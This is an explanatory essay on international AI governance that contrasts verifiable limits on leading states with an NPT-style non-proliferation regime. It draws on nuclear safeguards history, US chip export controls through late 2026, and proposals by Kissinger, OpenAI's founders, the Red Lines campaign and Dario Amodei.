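# Verifiable limits on advanced AI, and the case for combining them with non-proliferation

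## What are verifiable limits, and how do they differ from non-proliferation?

A verifiable limits regime is an international agreement under which every state, including the most advanced, caps its AI development and accepts checks that it is complying. A non-proliferation regime has the narrower aim of confining a dangerous technology to a small group of states, which remain mostly free to continue developing it. No treaty of either kind exists for AI, and people who call for one often have parts of both in mind.

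Verifiable limits and non-proliferation differ in where inspectors go. Suppose inspectors are checking whether anyone is building an AI system above an agreed size. Under verifiable limits, they visit data centres in Virginia and in Guizhou, a province in south-western China with a large cluster of them. Under non-proliferation, they visit data centres in Brazil, Turkey or Indonesia, but not those in Virginia or Guizhou, because the United States and China belong to the group that may hold the technology.

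This form of the distinction comes from three scholars of international politics, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. Their argument draws on the history of nuclear weapons, so following it takes some knowledge of both how companies make AI systems and what states agreed about nuclear weapons in 1968.

### What there is to inspect

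A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on a large amount of example data. This process is called a training run. For the largest models, it takes thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a data centre to work on one job for weeks or months.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is one FLOP. The sum is simple: the number of chips, times the operations each one really performs per second, times the number of seconds. Take 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and run them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand of the same chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days, which is why a rule about the size of a run and a rule about the size of a data centre are different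 rules. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, the speed of the hardware.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a common division of AI's ingredients into algorithms, data and computing power ("compute"), which chips provide. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal, so an inspector who finds one copy of a training program cannot tell how many others exist. The skill needed to write good algorithms is also fairly widespread. In the United States, a law against publishing software could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

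Hardware is easier to monitor because few companies make chips of data-centre quality, and those companies depend on some suppliers that have no competitors. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could in principle track each chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. Training also costs much more than use. In 2024 the article put the cost of computing power for training many frontier systems at around 100 million dollars, while each use of a finished model could cost as little as a few cents. Far fewer organisations can therefore build such a system than run one, so inspectors who monitor training have fewer places to watch.

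Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle, tracking uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while designing and assembling one is relatively simple. The parallel is helpful, but chips are harder to track. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and chips give off no such signal. The computing power needed for a given AI result also falls significantly every year, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede, so an inventory of chips becomes a less reliable guide to what their owner can do unless the rules change too.

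### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II, these states promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

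In return, the treaty affirms the non-nuclear states' right to peaceful nuclear technology, which other parties undertake to help them obtain. Under Article VI, all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also promise to pursue negotiations in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. This is the treaty's only provision for limits on the leading states, and it includes no deadline, numerical target or means of verification. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, non-nuclear states expressed growing frustration over the lack of progress, according to UNODA.

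The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance through a system called safeguards, which Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material on site, compare the plant's layout with the plans and keep parts of the plant under surveillance. To find secret facilities, they rely a good deal on tips from national intelligence agencies, as Baker describes, and many states have signed an additional protocol that makes it easier to follow up such tips. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and its staff carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

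The five nuclear-weapon states are not bound by this obligation, but all have signed "voluntary offer" agreements. Under these, the state lists facilities and the agency may choose which of them to inspect, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*. The United States excludes any facility whose activities have direct national security significance, and its agreement lets it add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". According to *IAEA Safeguards*, an explanation of the system that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last reviewed in December 2020, close to 300 US facilities were eligible for inspection and about 20 had been inspected since 1980. One was under inspection at the time, a storage vault at the Savannah River nuclear site.

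The United States signed its agreement to demonstrate, according to the NRC, that safeguards would not put other countries' nuclear facilities at an economic disadvantage, not to reassure anyone about American bombs. Few facilities are under safeguards in the five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Hiroshima for Peace, drawing on the agency's report for 2022, lists ten: two in China, three in France, one in Russia, three in the United Kingdom and one in the United States.

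The IAEA also reaches different conclusions for the two groups of states. For 75 non-nuclear states in 2024, it could conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concluded that material in the selected facilities had remained in peaceful activities or had left safeguards "as provided for in the agreements". Refusals to cooperate are treated differently too. When Iran would not let inspectors verify its highly enriched uranium, the European Union told the agency's board, in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), that this was a question of compliance with a binding agreement that Iran could not suspend "under any circumstances". The United States, by contrast, can take a site off its list without breaking any rule.

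### When a regime intervenes, and who enforces it

Emery-Xu and colleagues place the two regimes among nine categories of technology governance, defined by two dimensions. The first is whether a regime mainly intervenes during a technology's development, its proliferation (spread to new actors) or its deployment (use). The second is who enforces the regime: groups below the level of the state, such as firms and professional bodies; states themselves; or an international organisation.

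| | Subnational | National | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Professional guardrails on research | Technology caps | International Verification |
| **Proliferation** | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime (NPT+) | International Monopoly |
| **Deployment** | Soft law | National standards | International regulation |

The approaches in the left-hand column rely on experts' good sense and peer pressure. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilard talked a colleague, Louis Turner, out of publishing the idea for a plutonium bomb. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety measures for experiments that recombine DNA. Most regulation in force today, including the European Union's AI Act, belongs in the bottom row because it mainly governs how people use AI.

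Which row a government prefers depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. A government that fears the development process itself will want to intervene early, which also leaves later chances to catch what earlier checks miss. The preference also depends on the government's position in the race. A state that cannot tell whether it will win has reason to accept limits that bind everybody, while a state that expects to win has less reason to, and may prefer a regime that only stops others from joining the leaders. This largely explains why the top and middle rows appeal to different governments, or to the same government at different times.

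The choice of column depends on the kind of problem that states face. If everyone wants compatible rules and the difficulty is settling on one set, as with aviation standards, professional norms may hold without much policing. States may instead face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in game theory in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. According to the article, AI with military uses looks more like the second case, where firms and professional bodies lack the power to constrain states. The article also expresses doubt about national standards, which tend to weaken when each country fears that its rivals will cut corners. It therefore turns to the four boxes in the upper right of the table.

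NPT+ is an arrangement modelled on the nuclear treaty. It combines non-proliferation with norms of use among the states inside the club and compensation for those outside it. It belongs in the middle row because it governs who has the technology, and in the national column because states enforce it, with rewards and with penalties such as export controls. International Monopoly, in which a single international body develops the most advanced AI, is in the middle row for the same reason, though according to the paper it would also make limits on development much easier to impose.

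### Technology caps and International Verification

Verifiable limits take two forms, shown in the two boxes in the top row that involve states. (The article's chart labels the first "National Verification", but its text uses the term "technology caps".) In both, each party accepts a limit on the condition that the others accept it too. Both also leave firms and states to build AI, unlike a monopoly. The two forms differ in who can stop a violation.

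Suppose an American company wants to start a training run larger than the agreement allows. Under technology caps, the US government is responsible for stopping it through American law. An outside body may monitor compliance and report what it finds to China and the other parties, but it has no authority to end or disrupt the run. If the US government lets the run go ahead, the other parties have to respond themselves, by retaliating or by refusing to cooperate, for instance on chip supply.

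International Verification would give an international body some control over development itself. In the article's example, nobody can carry out a large training run without the body's permission. In the strongest version, this rule would also be built into the machines, making an unapproved run physically impossible. Researchers have begun to explore whether training runs could require digital keys, somewhat as launching a nuclear weapon often requires two people. The company in the example would then need permission from an agency outside the United States to use its own data centre for such a run. A military laboratory would need permission too if the agreement covered governments as well as firms.

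Technology caps demand less of a state's sovereignty, but they do not necessarily need less inspection. A state that relies on a rival government to police its own companies still has to know whether the policing happens, and know in time to respond.

### Two meanings of "an IAEA for AI"

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The phrase caught on because the IAEA has inspected nuclear plants for decades and nearly every country accepts it.

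Emery-Xu and colleagues think the example is misleading because it suggests that non-proliferation and inspection are two aspects of the same policy, when the IAEA treats states inside the nuclear club differently from states outside it. Their own chart shows how easily the two are confused. It lists the NPT as a precedent for non-proliferation and the IAEA as a precedent for International Verification, although IAEA inspectors hold most of the treaty's members to their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The listing makes sense if one takes the IAEA as a model of how an international inspectorate keeps accounts and visits sites. But as a model of whom to inspect, the IAEA is a precedent for checking states outside the nuclear club, such as Brazil, rather than states inside it, such as the United States.

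There is a precedent of sorts for inspections between the greatest powers. Under some of their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, sent inspectors to each other's weapon sites. Baker notes that they organised this between themselves, without the IAEA.

A proposal for an IAEA for AI therefore needs to specify how the agency would treat the leading states. If they get the terms that the five nuclear powers got, the agency would inspect data centres in some 180 countries, while the United States and China would each give it a list of civilian sites it could visit. An agency with the right to enter any large data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would be a different institution, and its founders would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments, which have the most to lose from it, to accept it.

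## How does an NPT-style regime spare the leading nations inspection?

An NPT-style regime does not cap what the United States and China build, so inspectors would have no limit to verify in either country. They would instead check what leaves the two countries and what other states acquire.

In their conclusion, Emery-Xu and colleagues rate NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral regimes they compare, though in their abstract they say it is too soon to tell. The case for NPT+ is largely that it requires little from the states whose agreement matters most.

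### Controls, norms and access

NPT+ begins with controls that keep the technology among its members. For AI, the obvious things to control are advanced chips and the machines that make them, but governments can also control finished models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. To comply with the order, it disabled both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export-control powers on a particular frontier model.

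The members of the club also agree among themselves on norms of use. The United States and China may already have one. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. They could settle such details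 in their "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

An NPT-style regime compensates states outside the leading group. The NPT offers such states help with nuclear power, and an AI regime would offer them access to AI services. Developers can provide this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. A hospital in Jakarta could then use an advanced model without Indonesia holding either the model or the chips that trained it.

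The supplier can end this kind of access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable the models abruptly after the June order. A state that gave up its own AI programme in exchange for access would want a guarantee against such an order, and only the government able to issue the order could give one. Such access also has to compete with an offer from China, which is courting other countries with open-source AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A country that downloads a model's learned parameters can keep using them whatever Beijing later decides, so it is better compensated, but nobody can take the model back.

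### Why the checks can be lighter

To check a cap on training runs, an official has to find out what the chips are computing, which means getting into a working data centre or its records. If an agreement only bars certain countries from having advanced chips, the official just has to find out where the chips are. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that tracking goods between states is less invasive than tracking what happens inside them. They expect this to hold for AI hardware and think it may hold for software too. The claim about software is less convincing, because a model can cross a border as a file.

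Limiting advanced AI to a small group of states also makes it easier to work out who has broken a rule. If only two or three states could have built the system behind an attack, investigators have a short list of suspects, and intelligence agencies have few programmes to watch. The leaders might then need to disclose only general matters, such as their military doctrines for using AI. That would allow them a great deal of secrecy, which AI may require because a state that lists its cyber weapons gives its rivals a chance to defend against them, whereas counting explosives doesn't make them less destructive.

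A missed violation also matters less under NPT+ than under a cap. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the first country to get nuclear weapons upset the balance of power much more than a tenth would. A middle-sized country that secretly builds an advanced model in violation of NPT+ has something the United States and China already have, whereas if China secretly exceeds a cap, it may have something nobody else has. Non-proliferation can therefore work with less reliable inspections. But this reasoning covers only the balance of power between states. The tenth country to get an advanced model could still matter a great deal if it let a dangerous model leak to terrorists.

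### How many states have to agree

Powerful states tend to fear agreements that limit their own power, because a rival might cheat or gain control of the body in charge. NPT+ preserves their lead, and if the regime collapsed they would still have their AI. They may even want to apply it to their allies. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, finds that great powers are more likely than other states to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, even among allies.

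An NPT-style regime can also start without everyone's consent. One state can act alone if it controls something that others need. The United States has done this with export controls on chips, partly because chipmakers around the world depend on American design software and would lose access to it if they broke the American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, traces these controls to a rule it released on 7 October 2022. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead attribute them to the "Chips Act", but that law mainly subsidises chip factories. How long the controls can work depends on how soon other countries develop their own software and chips.

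Suppliers can also coordinate without a treaty. Under the informal Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states exchange information about weapons and their precursors, and they police transfers to countries outside the group. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the arrangement is generally regarded as very successful. The Missile Technology Control Regime works similarly, and the countries that would like to buy missiles had no say in it.

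A treaty such as the NPT needs far more agreement than an arrangement among suppliers, but it can also bind states outside that group. Brazil, for example, has promised not to build nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check. When a suppliers' agreement keeps a country from buying a missile, that country has promised nothing. Because breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, the assurances it gives in one are also more believable. Such treaties have become rare, though. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and its predecessors used to produce a major agreement every few years, but the Conference has produced none for more than a quarter of a century.

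A government can begin with a small arrangement and hope to widen it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that talks between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually led to the NPT, and that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, grew from the G7 to 40 members.

### American chip controls in late 2026

Since 2022, US policy has moved both toward and away from NPT+. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which came closer to NPT+ than any US policy since. It controlled chips and the parameters of the most advanced models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would get access to the best American models and the chips needed to train them. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

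It also relaxed the controls on China. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind the best made by the American company Nvidia, with a 25% charge on each. Officials seem to have concluded that selling China older chips would slow its efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had officials review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

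A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again, this time on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or some 20 other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than three and a half years to do the work of the 10,000-chip training run, so the rule covers data centres far too small for the largest runs. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

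The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, bringing the number of countries under such requirements to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. The government can still act against a single model, as it did in June, but it no longer has a standing rule on models as it does on chips.

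These controls are non-proliferation by one leading nation against the other, because they group China with Russia, Iran and North Korea, whereas NPT+ would include China among the leading nations. The American example therefore shows that one state can start such a regime alone, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Washington and Beijing could run one together. China can also make acting alone expensive. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire.

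### What weakens non-proliferation

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect three obstacles, and the chip controls have already met all of them.

Controls tend to erode. Countries that cannot buy a useful technology lose money and protest, while firms in the leading nations want to sell it to them. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided". The pressure grows when the danger seems to recede. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a strict body called CoCom, which the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced after the Cold War ended. A regime that works well can therefore come to look unnecessary. The approval of the H200 fits this pattern to some extent, as does the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) one-year suspension, until 9 November 2026,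 of a rule extending controls to affiliates of listed companies. But the new rule on rented computing shows that a government can also tighten controls when it discovers a gap.

Leading nations also have reasons to supply their allies with security technology and to overlook their violations. On this account, the NPT worked because the United States gave it the same priority as rebuilding Europe. The great powers protected states that complied and threatened those that did not. As those security guarantees weaken, a country such as Ukraine may want its own nuclear weapons.

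The November rule treats countries very differently. Officials will review most applications to send chips to the United Arab Emirates with a presumption of approval, and some approved companies there need no licence at all. Malaysia and Brazil face new requirements because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", in the rule's words, although companies based in the United States are exempt if they file reports. Holland & Knight note that even chip designers based in Israel, a close American ally, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The Commerce Department says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting, but it has yet to show that it would do this to a country it needs for other reasons.

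The remaining obstacle is monitoring. South Africa developed nuclear weapons undetected, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think the spread of AI is probably harder to monitor, with the possible exception of chips. Even chips are difficult. Data centres in South-East Asia have increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers since 2022, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh reports this estimate in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, along with a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. DePue made the claim in a post on X, so it deserves some caution. Megaspeed, a Singapore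 company that rents chips in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese firms, is also suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

Renting chips weakens the argument that non-proliferation needs only light checks. Chips may reach Malaysia legally, but it still matters who uses them there. The US government has responded by requiring exporters to obtain information about a foreign data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows a licence is required. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Checks on countries outside the leading group can therefore become quite intrusive, while Malaysia gains no right to ask who is using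 a data centre in Virginia.

### Haves and have-nots

The most common complaint about the NPT is that it divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. NPT+ would do the same with AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this is probably unavoidable. The division could hurt more than the nuclear one, because a country can become rich without nuclear weapons, but if AI comes to do much of the world's work, a country barred from building it will have to buy that work from a country allowed to build it.

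Proponents reply that the leading nations can guarantee everyone else a share of the economic benefits, much as the IAEA helps non-nuclear states with nuclear technology. A formal guarantee might also persuade some weaker states to drop out of the race, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners. Proponents add that small countries already depend on large ones for AI because it is so expensive to develop, so the regime should be compared with that existing dependence rather than with a world of equals.

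This addresses the complaint about money better than the complaint about power. A country with guaranteed access would still have no say in what the leaders build, and it might also need security guarantees if it feared falling behind its neighbours. The NPT at least obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, though they have done little about it, whereas none of the three parts of NPT+ includes such an obligation.

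### When would NPT+ be enough?

Emery-Xu and colleagues reduce the choice to three questions, none of which they thought anyone could answer in 2024.

Whether other countries can enjoy the benefits of advanced AI without the risky inputs depends on how much the rest of the economy needs the same chips. If advanced AI needs specialised chips that the rest of the economy can do without, a government can restrict them without intolerable economic harm. If everything runs on the same chips, countries will not tolerate the restriction. The November rule suggests that the reality is somewhere in between. It requires a licence for data centres but exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products and videos, provided the government receives a report. Regulators had to separate harmless from risky uses of the same chips, and somebody has to check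 that the chips in an exempt data centre are used for nothing else.

*Does AI favour destruction over defence?* If AI helps small groups make weapons against which there is no defence, it must be kept in few hands, and any regime would have to include NPT+. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example from chemistry. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had a list of 40,000 candidates. It included the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the software predicted would be far more toxic. A list of molecules is a long way from a weapon, but the researchers had made it almost as an afterthought. Partial controls could do harm, however, if a threatened state with too few chips to keep up skipped safety work to save time and computing power. It might then build a more dangerous system than it would have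 built without the controls.

Non-proliferation might be sufficient for AI if the leaders' incentives to take risks level off, as they did with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, one more warhead added little, and they could agree in the START treaties to limit the number they deployed. The incentives might level off for AI if developers learn to make some class of systems reliably do what their creators intend. The leaders would then have little reason to choose a riskier design for a modest gain.

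Suppose, for illustration, that each state with advanced AI runs an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every year. With *n* such states, the chance of getting through *T* years without a catastrophe is 0.99 raised to the power *nT*. Over 50 years, that is under 1% with ten states and about 37% with two. Having fewer such states therefore helps a great deal, but the chance still falls towards zero over time. If the yearly risk instead halves every year, two states have about a 96% chance of never having a catastrophe. In November 2026 the US government did not think the value of a lead had levelled off. On the day he announced the agreement on human control, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

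## Who has called for verifiable limits, and what did they ask for?

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, "technology leaders and diplomats" had begun to call for verifiable limits by 2024. Their only citation is page 165 of *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The only diplomat and technology leader they cite are therefore Kissinger and Schmidt. Many more people have since asked for limits on AI, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but few have asked for inspectors in the United States and China.

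### Kissinger's framework for rivals

Kissinger and his co-authors want the major countries to start talking about military AI before a crisis forces them to. Gizmodo quotes them as writing that governments and companies should "pursue their competition within a framework of verifiable limits". Negotiators would try to moderate an arms race and would make sure that each side knew "in general terms" what the other was doing.

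Such limits would bind the United States and China, so the book goes beyond non-proliferation. But it sets no numerical limit and doesn't say who would check compliance, and a government can learn in general terms what its rival is doing without entering a data centre. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite pages 173–174 of the book to support the modest disclosures that they count in favour of NPT+. The book therefore calls for limits on the leading nations, but it is weak evidence that anyone was demanding inspections to verify them.

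The authors also explain why verifying limits would be hard. Both deterrence and disarmament depend on predicting what the other side is thinking, and an AI that flies an aircraft or looks for targets may follow a logic that an adversary cannot understand. A country that builds a weapon with AI may not know exactly how powerful it is or how it will behave, so even an honest government could not declare its strength accurately. The authors do not want the competition to stop, because they argue that if the United States and its allies halted their own progress, the world would become less balanced rather than more peaceful.

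Kissinger had been gloomier two years earlier. "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons," he told an audience at MIT, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). But in 2023 he and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an article urging the American and Chinese leaders to discuss AI face to face when they met in San Francisco that November.

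### OpenAI's international authority

The proposal closest to inspected limits on leading nations came from OpenAI, which would itself be subject to inspection. In May 2023, three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in *Governance of superintelligence*. They had in mind systems far more capable than any that existed at the time. They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

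Their international authority would cover "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". It could inspect systems, demand audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely developers released their systems and dictate how securely they kept them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the efforts it had to inspect. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and each country would decide what an AI system may say.

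Most discussion of an IAEA for AI leaves open whether every country would face the same terms. The founders' proposal covers "any effort", so a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would come under the authority on the same terms as one in Brazil. Because the authority could restrict a developer directly, the proposal is a version of International Verification rather than technology caps. The founders did not discuss military programmes or what would happen if a government turned the inspectors away.

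They also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, which would be close to an International Monopoly. Or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, backed by the new authority. Limiting growth requires an agreed measure of capability, and the founders did not propose such a measure.

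The founders wrote that the world would "eventually" need the authority, but they were not asking for limits in 2023. Companies could first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. The founders thought the AI systems of the day carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that some other industry leaders went further at the time and called for a temporary moratorium on the most advanced research.

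António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA. Emery-Xu and colleagues list him among the advocates of verified restrictions on how AI is developed and used, but his support for such an agency leaves open whether it would inspect the countries that lead in AI. Member states would have to decide that, since a Secretary-General cannot create the agency himself. Guterres did set up an advisory board on AI to provide guiding principles.

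### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. It launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

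A red line forbids a particular thing, whereas a cap sets a size or level that nobody may exceed. The signatories left governments to choose the red lines, but the organisers suggested some, including a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human approval. The first concerns how armed forces use AI, and checking it would mean looking into nuclear command systems, which are among a state's most secret systems. The second concerns what developers build, so it works much like a cap, and checking it would mean testing systems inside the laboratories.

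The signatories wanted every provider of advanced AI, including American and Chinese companies, to be held to the same minimum standards. They did not ask for a particular inspectorate with the right to enter those companies' data centres. The call is therefore a full demand for verifiable limits only if governments choose lines that restrict development and then agree on who checks compliance.

Governments are about to miss the deadline. In early December 2026, no international agreement on red lines existed, and none was close. The nearest thing was Trump and Xi's unwritten understanding on military AI, which covers only two countries. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling on nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI.

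In March 2026, Bengio and Ressa also signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration with less about limits. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and senior officials, published it with 16 signatories, including three former presidents, two former prime ministers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. The signatories reject the claim that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They single out military uses, threats to human rights, and the electricity and water that data centres consume.

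The signatories want governments to manage AI urgently and the United Nations to play an essential part, but they propose no cap, inspection or treaty. Their declaration is evidence that prominent people in several countries, including one in China, want governments to control AI more firmly, but not that they want verifiable limits.

### Anthropic's speed limit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for independent evaluators with the same access as a company's own employees, for governments and industry to coordinate, and for countries to cooperate on AI safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics wondered whether tighter rules would restrict competition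 and let established companies shape the standards.

On 30 November he followed this with a second part, which proposes five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains, and the authorities could block a model that was too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to develop better ones, and could not keep training or deploying more capable models unless their safeguards improved too.

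The waiting period is the most specific limit in any of these calls. A company that had developed a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a successor. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the rule to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

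A rough calculation shows what he means. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. It can produce about two generations a year, or about 1.4 with a 90-day wait between them. If AI then speeds up the research until each generation takes 30 days, the company could produce 12 a year without the wait but only three with it. The wait therefore slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would still allow the fast developer about eight generations a year.

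Enforcing Amodei's rule on self-improvement requires knowing what a company does with its unreleased models. The size of a data centre or its electricity bill would not show whether a new model was answering customers' questions or designing its successor, but an evaluator with an employee's access might notice. The rule therefore depends on Amodei's evaluators, who would see more than the inspectors in most other proposals.

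But Amodei's limits would apply only in the United States. He wants Congress to pass them as a federal minimum, leaving states free to go further. His approach to China is non-proliferation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants the United States to tighten controls by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He argues that the resulting lead would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.

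If China passed a matching law and each country could check the other, the result would be technology caps. Amodei's November principles are at most the American half of such an agreement. Chinese officials would have to trust American agencies and evaluators when they said that American companies were waiting 90 days, and the proposed export controls would give Chinese officials little reason to impose the same wait on Chinese companies.

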